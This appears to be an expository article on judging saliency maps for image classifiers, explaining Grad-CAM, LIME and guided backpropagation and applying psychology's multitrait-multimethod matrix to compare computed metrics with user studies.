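# Do user studies and mathematical metrics agree on the quality of saliency maps? A multitrait-multimethod analysis

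## Saliency maps and the ways they are judged

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered to an image classifier's output. It is an array of scores, one for each pixel or region of the image, and is usually displayed as a heatmap. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people, have written many saliency algorithms to compute these maps, but they disagree about how to tell a good map from a bad one. Some calculate a quality score from the map, the classifier and the image. Others show people the maps and either test how well those people do at a task or ask for their opinion. These methods often rank the same algorithms differently.

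### One photograph, three maps

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave a photograph of a dog and a cat to VGG-16, a neural network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network returns one number per category, and the numbers add up to one. "Boxer", the dog's breed, received 0.40, and "tiger cat" received less. These numbers don't show whether the 0.40 came from the dog's face, its coat, or something in the background that often appears in pictures of boxers. A saliency map for "boxer" should show which parts of the photograph produced that number, and a map for "tiger cat" should mark a different part.

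The saliency algorithms Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation recur in research that compares metrics with user studies. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, chose them for their popularity. By April 2025, the Grad-CAM and LIME papers had each been cited about 23,000 times, and the guided backpropagation paper about 6,000 times.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of the network, which holds a stack of small grids. Each grid records how strongly a learned pattern, such as a pointed ear, appears at each place in the image. The algorithm computes how much a small change in each cell would change the score for "boxer", averages these values into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. In VGG-16 the grids have only 14 by 14 cells, so the map is a soft blob on the dog when enlarged to fit the photograph.

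LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's internals. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that uses the visible patches to predict the classifier's score. The map shows only the patches with the largest positive weights.

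*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. The method sends a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels, layer by layer, and blocks it at any unit where either the forward activation or the backward signal is negative. The resulting map is sharp and full of edges, like a pencil drawing, but it changes little with the class being explained. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are nearly the same.

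So the same classifier, photograph and category can yield three very different maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that choosing between such maps is difficult because there is no ground truth, meaning a correct map to compare them with.

### The missing answer key

Checking the classifier itself is easy, because a person has labelled the photograph and "boxer" is either right or wrong. Many metrics check the map in a similar way, by measuring how much of it falls inside an outline that someone has drawn around the dog. This tests whether the map matches the dog's location, but the map is meant to show what the classifier used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a recent variant of Grad-CAM, points out that a map can fit the object and still misrepresent a classifier that relied on the surroundings, while a map that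 correctly shows this reliance will score badly against the outline.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The right map for this classifier marks the snow, but a person asked what makes a wolf a wolf would mark the animal. The first map meets the standard of faithfulness, how well a map reflects what the model used, and the second meets that of plausibility, how far a map matches what a person would consider relevant. In text classification too, explanations that do well on computed metrics often miss the words that people annotated as evidence, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

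Ribeiro and colleagues knew what their classifier was doing because they had deliberately set it up that way. Nobody knows this about an ordinary classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct label, and the features that influence the model's prediction, including spurious ones. Faithfulness concerns the features that influence the prediction, which are hard to establish for real data.

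Anyone can inspect every weight in a neural network and repeat the calculation that produced 0.40, but this does not give a short and correct account of which pixels mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation might have to be the entire description of the model, which no one could read. Anything shorter involves choices about what "mattered" means, and Wang and colleagues show that the model's output does little to settle them. An image with *d* pixels needs *d* importance scores, but the classifier gives a single prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores are compatible with it. Intuitively, removing an important part of an image should make the prediction drop, but blanking out part of a photograph also creates an image unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the drop may come from that.

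Looking at the map to see whether it makes sense doesn't help much either. If the map for "boxer" highlights the background, either the classifier relied on the background or the map is wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation metrics, points out that a sensible-looking map is just as ambiguous, because a bad map of a bad classifier can highlight the dog by accident. A viewer who believes that map will trust a flawed model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, also treats visual inspection as insufficient, citing earlier tests in which some saliency algorithms were insensitive to the parameters of the model they were explaining.

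### Three families of evaluation

Without a ground truth, researchers rely on indirect evidence, which Kares and colleagues sort into mathematical metrics, user performance measures and user ratings. The *Grad-CAM* paper contains an example of each. In all three, Selvaraju and colleagues compared guided backpropagation with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps.

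A computer calculates mathematical metrics from the map, the model and the image, without human judgments. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, recorded how much the classifier's score changed, and checked whether the patches with the largest effect were also the ones the map rated highest. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, both of which are low. The measured effects of covering patches also form a kind of saliency map, which the researchers chose to trust as the reference.

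User performance measures record how well people do a task with a saliency map. In one study, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, looked at maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and named the kind that each map depicted. They were right 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with guided backpropagation.

User ratings record what people say about the map or the model. Another 54 workers saw maps from two classifiers that had made the same correct prediction, and rated which classifier seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 was the more accurate of the two, and the average rating in its favour was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. This rating resembles a task because one answer was better than the other, whereas the questionnaires about trust and satisfaction that Kares and colleagues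 used have no right answer.

Here the three families agreed, and Guided Grad-CAM did best each time. However, workers identified the object in 53 percent of cases with deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. That was nine points more than with guided backpropagation, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought the guided backpropagation maps were more pleasing to look at. They did not measure this impression, but it suggests that people may prefer maps that help them less.

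An older and coarser division runs between evaluation with people and evaluation without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation into real use, for instance with doctors making diagnoses.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it.
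- Functionally-grounded evaluation dispenses with people and relies on some formal definition as a proxy for the quality of an explanation.

Mathematical metrics are functionally-grounded. User performance measures and user ratings can belong to either of the two levels that involve people, though both Mechanical Turk experiments were human-grounded. Tests with experts on real tasks are still rare, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, even though they are often the most useful for making a decision.

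### Why agreement matters

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that metrics are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property being computed is worth having. They also list how to choose good proxies among the field's open problems. In practice, many researchers use metrics without doing such experiments first.

Metrics take less time and money than user studies. Kares and colleagues paid 175 people £6 each, about £1,050 in all, to judge maps from three algorithms on twelve categories of image. Each participant needed roughly half an hour, and an ethics board had to approve the study first. A metric needs only computing time, can run over thousands of images and many classifiers, and does not vary with a participant's mood or taste. Some researchers therefore hope that metrics can partly replace user studies, while others regard them only as a complement.

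In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimated how many papers test explanations with people. Of the 18,254 papers on explainable AI they found in the Scopus database, 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested such tests, and 128 of these had run one, which is 0.7 percent of the total. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not the ordinary term "user study". Yet even in an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, only about one in five evaluated with users.

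Researchers who tune their algorithms to score well on faithfulness metrics assume that a better score means better understanding for the person who reads the map. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit. If it is false, the field could spend years improving scores without helping users, or prefer algorithms that leave users worse off.

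In an analysis with 166 participants, Kares and colleagues found that the three families of measures led to different conclusions about the algorithms. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven mathematical metrics, while Grad-CAM helped people most in estimating how accurate the classifier was. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the algorithms. The result for guided backpropagation also fits poorly with the *Grad-CAM* paper, where it had the lowest faithfulness score of all the algorithms compared.

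Whether the families converge is thus an empirical question that a single study of three algorithms cannot settle. If they do not converge, it is harder to tell which is at fault. The metric might be a poor measure of faithfulness. The user task might be a poor measure of understanding, for instance because people can guess the answer from the photograph and ignore the map. Or both might work well and measure different things. Dembinsky and colleagues call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether an explanation helps its users, but they also hold that people cannot reliably tell a faulty map from a faulty model, so a user study cannot serve as the standard for faithfulness.

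Psychologists face a similar problem because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They can use a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check whether different tests measure the same thing.

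## Construct validity and how the multitrait-multimethod matrix works

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests can be checked against an outside standard, called a criterion. For example, if an employer gives applicants a task with blocks only to predict how well they will work, a psychologist can compare the scores with their later performance. Tests of anxiety have no such criterion, and the committee introduced the term construct validity for tests like these. A construct is a postulated attribute that psychologists expect test scores to reflect. Cronbach and Meehl, two members of the committee, explained the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

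### Why one criterion is not enough

In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a psychologist suspects that people who carefully count the dots when copying a figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings of the same people. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist describes an easy-going man who leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter, which decided the rating. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so the psychiatrist's rating is not automatically the one to trust when the two disagree.

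A better criterion for checking the psychiatrist would itself need checking. Cronbach and Meehl also imagine four tests and a psychiatrist's rating that all correlate positively. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Picking one of the five as the standard for the other four would be arbitrary. The correlations support only the conclusion that all five measure something in common.

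A measure can turn out to be better than the criterion that helped establish it. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer earned some trust because it roughly agreed with them. But observers agreed better about the mercury than about their sensations, melting points of the same material came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. People now trust the thermometer over touch when the two disagree. Intelligence tests were also first judged against teachers' opinions, but when a child scores 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists now ask what misled the teachers. A mathematical metric for saliency maps could in principle start from agreement with users and later be used to correct their judgments, but it would need comparable evidence.

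### The network of predicted relations

Cronbach and Meehl propose a network of predictions in place of a single criterion. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Further findings help decide between the two. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest on average and psychopathic personalities lowest. The scores are almost unrelated to social class and vocational aims, which makes the ambition hypothesis hard to maintain.

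The case rests on a theory of anxiety that predicts both the substantial correlations and the negligible ones, not on any single result. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory's interlocking laws a nomological network. These laws can relate observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to each other. At least some must involve observations, or no evidence could refute the network. A network for faithfulness might predict that covering the regions a faithful map marks will change the classifier's output more than covering other regions, and that people who see the map will predict that output better than people who don't.

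The construct gets its meaning from the network, so researchers with different networks can reasonably disagree about the same evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same result may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. Researchers who disagree about what it means for a pixel to have "mattered" can likewise disagree about whether a test measures faithfulness.

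Construct validity is a matter of degree. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, and Cronbach and Meehl use this to set rough bounds. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, at least 16 percent of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, about 36 percent may be relevant, although the task could share some irrelevant variation with the test. The relevant part would then lie between 36 and 84 percent.

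When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. The network also gives little guidance on which measurements to collect. Trochim's guide for students of research methods, *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to supply the procedure that the network lacked.

### Building the matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every test combines a trait with a method. The trait is what the test is meant to measure, and the method is every part of the procedure that could also be used to measure something else, such as a multiple-choice format or a particular rater. Both affect the scores, and the part of the variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance.

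Psychologists had noticed this long before the matrix existed. In 1920, E. L. Thorndike found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He thought this was much too high to be true and concluded that a rater's general impression of a teacher had influenced both ratings, an effect he called halo. His argument depends on knowing roughly what the real correlation should be. Campbell and Fiske argued that a researcher needs several traits and several methods to demonstrate method variance clearly, because otherwise two tests might correlate through similar traits or similar procedures.

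The smallest matrix therefore has two traits, each measured by the same two methods, which makes four measures. The researcher applies all four to the same people, or whatever else is being measured, and correlates each pair of measures, which gives six correlations. Three traits and three methods give nine measures and 36 correlations. Campbell and Fiske's largest matrix, with 22 personality traits and three sources of ratings, had 2,145 correlations.

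Each cell belongs to one of four kinds, depending on what the two measures share:

| Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's name | What the value reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | How consistently a measure agrees with itself |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | Agreement about the trait across methods |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Related traits, a shared method, or both |
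| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | Related traits, or overlap between the methods |

Any set of scores correlates perfectly with itself, so the researcher fills the cells in the first row with estimates of reliability instead, for example by giving the same test twice and correlating the results. These estimates belong in the matrix because random error lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.45 between two erratic measures can therefore indicate a stronger underlying relationship than the same correlation between two very consistent ones.

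The correlations in the last row, where the measures share neither trait nor method, should normally be the lowest. They serve as a baseline and should be close to zero if the traits are unrelated and the methods have nothing in common.

### The four criteria and a fifth guideline

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix with four criteria.

1. **Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate.** The values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to encourage further work. This is convergent validity. If a value is near zero, the researcher has no evidence that the two measures capture the same trait.
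2. **Those correlations should exceed the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.** The comparison uses the values in the same row and column of the different-method block. If a measure agrees just as well with a different trait measured in a different way, its agreement with its supposed partner is not specific to their trait.
3. **They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.** Otherwise the way of measuring may affect the scores more than the trait does. Campbell and Fiske thought that failure here was probably typical of research on differences between people.
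4. **The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are involved.** If two traits are closely related in questionnaires and unrelated in observations, at least one of the methods may be distorting the relation, or the trait may mean something different in each.

The last three criteria concern discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different traits be distinguishable. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed the second criterion, which may sound too obvious to state, even when the same-trait correlations were substantial.

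Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, credit the 1959 paper with five guidelines. The first four match the criteria above. The fifth, which they describe as a corollary of the fourth, is that different traits should correlate about equally strongly, on average, within each method. If traits correlate 0.70 on average in questionnaires and 0.20 in observations, the questionnaires may be adding a good deal of method variance, even if the correlations rank in the same order in both.

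To apply the fourth guideline, Marsh and colleagues use a profile-similarity index. They list the correlations between traits under one method, do the same for another method, and correlate the two lists. Their example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. It covers five traits, including self-concept and achievement, and treats school subjects as the methods. The index was 0.99 for every pair of science subjects and between 0.83 and 0.86 for mathematics paired with a science. The traits therefore relate to one another in almost the same way across the sciences, and a little differently in mathematics. Marsh and colleagues estimate these correlations with a statistical model that corrects for measurement error, whereas Campbell and Fiske used the observed correlations.

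Reading the original matrix takes judgment. Trochim compares it to a physician reading an X-ray and notes that two competent researchers can reach different conclusions. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, list this among the early objections, since Campbell and Fiske offered no way to quantify how far a matrix met the criteria. Other critics objected that the criteria did not separate method variance from random error, and that they depended on unstated assumptions that a method affects all traits equally and that different methods are unrelated. These objections are fair and led to a large family of statistical models. Still, at least half the studies Schmitt and Stults reviewed only reported the correlations and discussed them using the original criteria.

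### An invented example with saliency maps

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher measures two traits of 100 saliency maps, faithfulness and conciseness, which means how little of the image a map marks. The researcher measures each trait with both a computed score and a user task, so each map gets four scores.

For conciseness, a program calculates how few regions hold most of the map's total score, and people try to name the marked regions after a brief look. For faithfulness, the program covers the marked regions and records how far the classifier's score falls, and people use the map to predict the classifier's output. Higher scores are always better. The correlations are as follows, with the same-trait values in bold:

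| | Conciseness, computed | Faithfulness, computed | Conciseness, user task | Faithfulness, user task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conciseness, computed** | (reliability) | | | |
| **Faithfulness, computed** | 0.50 | (reliability) | | |
| **Conciseness, user task** | **0.60** | 0.20 | (reliability) | |
| **Faithfulness, user task** | 0.15 | **0.45** | 0.30 | (reliability) |

Both traits meet the first criterion. Maps with a good computed score for conciseness also tend to do well in the conciseness task (0.60), and the two faithfulness measures agree less closely (0.45). Both traits also meet the second criterion, because 0.60 and 0.45 are well above the 0.15 and 0.20 between measures that share neither trait nor method, so the results look satisfactory on these two criteria alone.

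The third criterion compares the bold values with the correlation between conciseness and faithfulness within each method, which is 0.50 for the computed scores and 0.30 for the user tasks. Conciseness meets the criterion because its value of 0.60 exceeds both. Faithfulness, at 0.45, exceeds only the 0.30, so it fails. The computed faithfulness score correlates more strongly with the computed conciseness score than with the user task meant to measure faithfulness.

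The two obvious explanations are that concise maps really are more faithful, or that something in the computation favours the same maps on both scores. For instance, a map with one small, strong peak could count as concise and also produce a large drop when that peak is covered with an unnatural grey patch. If the traits were really so closely related, they should also correlate strongly across methods, but there the correlation is only 0.15 or 0.20. Campbell and Fiske take this kind of gap as the sign of method variance, provided the measures are about equally reliable. Here the gap is at least 0.30 for the computed scores and at least 0.10 for the user tasks, which suggests, but does not establish, that method variance mainly affects the computed scores. The difference between 0.45 and 0.50 is also small. With 100 maps, each of these correlations has a standard error of about 0.08, so a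 second sample could easily reverse their order.

The fourth criterion cannot be applied to this matrix because two traits form only one pair. Each method therefore supplies one correlation (0.50 for the computed scores and 0.30 for the user tasks), which leaves no pattern to compare. With a third trait, such as plausibility, each method would supply three correlations, and the researcher could check whether the same pair of traits is the most closely related under both. In the synthetic matrix that Campbell and Fiske use to explain their criteria, traits A and B are the closest pair under every method. They correlate 0.51 under the first method and 0.68 under the second, where the other two pairs correlate 0.59 and 0.58. The correlations are generally higher under the second method, but the order of the pairs is the same.

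Three correlations per method are still very few, so some agreement in their order will arise by chance. The number of trait pairs grows quickly, from three with three traits to ten with five and 231 with 22. Marsh and colleagues accept a minimum of two traits and two methods but find three or more of each useful, particularly traits. Their fifth guideline would still allow a comparison of 0.50 with 0.30 here. The difference again hints at more method variance in the computed scores, but this is weak evidence because each average contains only one correlation.

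A result like this would not be unusual in psychology. In most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected, method variance exceeded trait variance. One matrix compared naval officers' ratings of their own leadership behaviour with ratings by their subordinates, and only one of eleven variables met even the second criterion. Cote and Buckley (1987), in *Estimating Trait, Method, and Error Variance*, examined 70 published data sets and found that traits accounted on average for less than half of the variance in the measures. In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) doubted that published matrices were improving.

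### Why a high correlation alone proves little

Campbell and Fiske complain that most studies report only part of a matrix, which can mislead readers. For example, a study may report only the correlation between two measures of one trait, or only the correlations among several traits measured in one way.

One of their examples concerns attitudes towards authority. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated 0.64. This is weak evidence of a general attitude towards authority, because attitudes towards peers, who have no authority, correlated just as highly with attitudes towards fathers (0.65) and more highly with attitudes towards bosses (0.76). The same people also described all three by ticking words on a checklist, and their attitudes towards their bosses on the checklist correlated −0.10 with those from the interviews. The interview method seems to have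 produced much of the 0.64, and nothing else in the matrix supports a general attitude towards authority.

The same effect occurs in animals, so it does not come only from how people fill in forms. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel. This was about as high as the correlations between repeated wheel measurements of hunger (0.83) and of thirst (0.92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus, an obstruction box.

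Those high values came from shared methods, but a correlation between different methods can also mislead. A study of 166 people compared ratings by their peers with objective measures of intelligence and effort. Rated and measured intelligence correlated 0.46, which on its own would suggest decent validity. However, rated intelligence also correlated 0.46 with measured effort. Peers may have judged hard workers to be more intelligent, or responded to some general quality that affects both intelligence and effort. In either case, the first correlation does not show that the ratings measure intelligence in particular.

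A correlation between a faithfulness metric and a user task is hard to interpret without measuring at least one other trait of the saliency maps, because both scores could depend on how concise the maps are. A hypothetical correlation of 0.45 would be stronger evidence that the two measure the same trait if the cross-trait correlations were 0.15 and 0.20 than if they were 0.40.

A modest correlation can therefore also be convincing. When Campbell and Fiske compared trainee psychologists' ratings of themselves with ratings by teammates who had lived with them for six days, the two sets of ratings correlated only 0.31 to 0.46 on the four best of the 22 traits. These correlations were convincing because hardly any correlation between different traits exceeded them. The traits were also related to one another in a similar way in both sets. Across all 231 pairs of traits, the correlations in the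 self-ratings correlated 0.84 with those in the teammates' ratings.

Whether something counts as a trait or as method depends partly on the researcher's purpose. In the 1930s, R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with one of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske picked out three subtests of each, covering memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social intelligence subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.31 to 0.48 with the mental alertness subtests of the same kind, so they gave no support to social intelligence as a separate trait. Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same correlations, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and the social or abstract content as the method. In this arrangement, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know how concise saliency maps are will treat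 conciseness as a trait, while one who wants a pure measure of faithfulness will treat the influence of conciseness as contamination.

### Why the methods should be independent

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall between the two. Two metrics that both cover parts of an image and record the change in the classifier's score are near the reliability end, even if they have different names, so they can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A metric and a user task are much further apart, although they still share the map, the image and the classifier.

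If two methods overlap, every correlation between them can rise, including those between different traits. The researcher can still check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the rest, but their absolute size may be inflated. One of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske discuss compares knowledge of mechanical facts and electrical facts, each tested with verbal and with pictorial questions. The same-trait correlations were 0.61 and 0.51, and the correlations between different traits in different formats were nearly as high, at 0.49 and 0.45. Knowledge of the two subjects may really be related, because someone who has worked in industry learns about both. But the two methods were also similar. Both tests used multiple-choice questions and the same kind of answer sheet, and some people are better or more conscientious at taking such tests. Separating these explanations would take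 methods that differ more and traits that are less closely related.

Contact between the people who provide the scores has a similar effect. Professional staff also rated the trainee psychologists, after seeing the teammates' ratings. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated 0.71 with the teammates', while the trainees' own ratings correlated 0.48 with the staff's and 0.46 with the teammates'. Campbell and Fiske attributed the higher correlation only partly to this contact, because staff and teammates also both saw the trainees from outside and each group's score combined the views of three judges. They gave most weight to the comparison between the trainees and their teammates, who had rated separately.

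Measures that share a method can also vary in how independent they are. In a study of 125 people in groups, observers rated each person's popularity and expansiveness (how many others the person seemed to like) as part of the same task, and the two ratings correlated 0.84. When the group members instead named their own friends and guessed whom others would choose, as two separate tasks, the correlation was 0.47. A user study that asks the same participants to judge several properties of a map on one page risks similarly high correlations between those judgments.

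Campbell and Fiske therefore advise researchers to choose methods that they have no prior reason to expect will share method variance. Where that is impossible, researchers should vary the materials, the setting, the people who supply the data, and the scoring as much as they can. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated in theory, because high correlations between related traits are hard to distinguish from method variance. Agreement between two clearly different methods meets the minimum requirement for convergence. Discrimination is never complete, because a measure of faithfulness that differs from a measure of conciseness may not differ from a measure of plausibility.

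Fiske uses temperature as an example of close agreement between methods. Physicists have about twenty ways of measuring it, and theory explains how they are connected. Psychologists have no comparable theory of their methods, and some of their constructs may be measurable by only one method. Fiske warns that such a construct may be inseparable from its method. This is a real possibility for faithfulness, because researchers usually compute it and people may not be able to judge it from a saliency map.

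## Choosing the traits, measurement methods and objects for saliency maps

Before computing any correlation, a researcher has to decide which properties of saliency maps to measure, how to measure each one, and which objects to score. Psychologists rarely worry about the last decision because they usually test people. With saliency maps, a researcher can score individual maps, the algorithms that produce them, the classes of images they come from, or the classifiers they explain. The same data can give very different correlations depending on this choice.

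### Which traits to include

Kares and colleagues measured trust and six other properties that recur throughout the literature:

| Trait | Meaning | How Kares and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The map reflects what the model used | Three scores that track the classifier's output as pixels disappear or reappear |
| Robustness | Small changes to the image barely change the map | A score for how much the map changes when the image changes slightly |
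| Conciseness | The map marks only a little of the image | Two scores for how concentrated the map is |
| Localisation | The map falls on the object | The share of the map's total score inside a box that a person drew around the object |
| Usefulness for understanding | The map helps people anticipate what the classifier will do | Two tasks: estimating the classifier's accuracy for a class, and saying which of six further images it would get right |
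| Satisfaction | People feel that they understand the system and are content with the explanation | Eight questionnaire items |

Kares and colleagues also predicted how some of these traits would be related, which amounts to a small nomological network. Concise maps should be easier to understand because they direct attention to a few regions. Users should prefer robust maps, since maps that differ between nearly identical images make a classifier harder to follow. Localisation should correlate strongly with people's evaluations, because people also classify a photograph by finding the object in it. Because these predictions link different traits, a high correlation would support the theory but would not show that two measures capture the same trait.

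Six traits are a small selection. For their review, Dembinsky and colleagues read 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. They merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups and assigned the groups to seven properties: fidelity (their word for faithfulness), plausibility, parsimony (conciseness), continuity (robustness), consistency (running the algorithm twice gives the same map), coverage (every input gets a map) and efficiency (the algorithm is fast and works with many models). They left out measures that need participants, so usefulness and satisfaction would be additional properties. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties, including whether an explanation gives its own degree of certainty and whether users can interact with it.

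Researchers have given these properties unequal attention. Of the 41 groups, 18 directly target faithfulness and three more do so partly, while 12 target plausibility and only one targets efficiency. Despite this focus on faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues found no generally accepted way to measure it, and they note that one strong metric can be worth more than many weak ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same situation for language models, where tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

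Another difficulty is that the literature uses several names for the same trait. Conciseness is also called parsimony, compactness, complexity and simplicity, and robustness is also called continuity, stability and sensitivity. A researcher who relied on names could enter one trait into the matrix twice and mistake the strong correlation between the two entries for a relationship between different traits. This could easily happen with localisation, which Dembinsky and colleagues count as a form of plausibility because it compares the map with what a person would mark. A matrix that includes plausibility can therefore use localisation as one way of measuring plausibility rather than as a separate trait.

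### Why a faithful map can look wrong

Researchers confuse faithfulness with plausibility more often than any other pair of traits here, or at least with worse consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that many papers measure one of the two without saying which. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

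For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a faithful map scores close to zero on localisation, because hardly any of it lies on the animal. If the classifier had relied on the animal instead, one map could score well on both faithfulness and localisation. The correlation between faithfulness and plausibility therefore depends partly on the classifier, and a researcher who tests only classifiers that rely on the object itself may find the two traits hard to tell apart.

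Many evaluations nevertheless treat human annotations as the correct answer. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way of explaining models. Of these, 73 evaluated exactly one property quantitatively, and that property was often agreement with what people already know or expect.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue against this practice in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, using an experiment on text. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7 percent right. When they deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and the answer options, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0 percent of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person can't do the task without the question and would surely mark it as important. A faithful explanation of many of the model's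 unchanged answers would give the question little weight, so it would score poorly when compared with human annotations.

Ju and colleagues concede that agreement with human annotations has some value. Most algorithms that compute such explanations never see the annotations, so a match presumably comes from the model. On this view, agreement is weak evidence for an explanation, but disagreement is not evidence against it. Even this weak evidence is doubtful for saliency maps because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, trivial baselines such as always marking the centre can do well on these comparisons. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a blob there will match the annotation whatever the classifier does.

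A localisation score therefore belongs in the plausibility row of the matrix, and its agreement with a user rating cannot validate a measure of faithfulness. Plausibility still matters, since people may ignore maps that make no sense to them.

### Most cells of the matrix are empty

Kares and colleagues measure each of the six traits in the table above with only one kind of method. They compute the first four, test usefulness with tasks and ask about satisfaction. In a grid of six traits by three measurement methods, the study fills six of the 18 cells.

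The study by Kares and colleagues has no correlations that could show convergent validity, because any two of its measures that differ in method also differ in trait. A near-zero correlation between a faithfulness metric and users' estimates of accuracy would fall in the part of the matrix where Campbell and Fiske expect the lowest values, so it could not show that either measure had failed. The design suits the practical question of whether metrics could replace user studies, but it cannot separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method.

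This gap is common in the field. Nauta and colleagues found a quantitative evaluation in 58 percent of the papers they examined and a user study in far fewer. Even the user studies seldom fill the missing cells, because researchers tend to ask people about trust and satisfaction and measure faithfulness and robustness with a program.

Computed metrics for the same trait also tend to use similar procedures. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the 41 groups of metrics by how much they interfere with the model or its input. Almost all conciseness and plausibility metrics use only the map or the model's ordinary behaviour, while all robustness metrics require changing the image or the model. Only faithfulness has metrics at every level of interference. If a study's conciseness and plausibility metrics correlate with each other but not with its robustness metric, the traits may really be related in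 this way, or the metrics may agree because they follow similar procedures.

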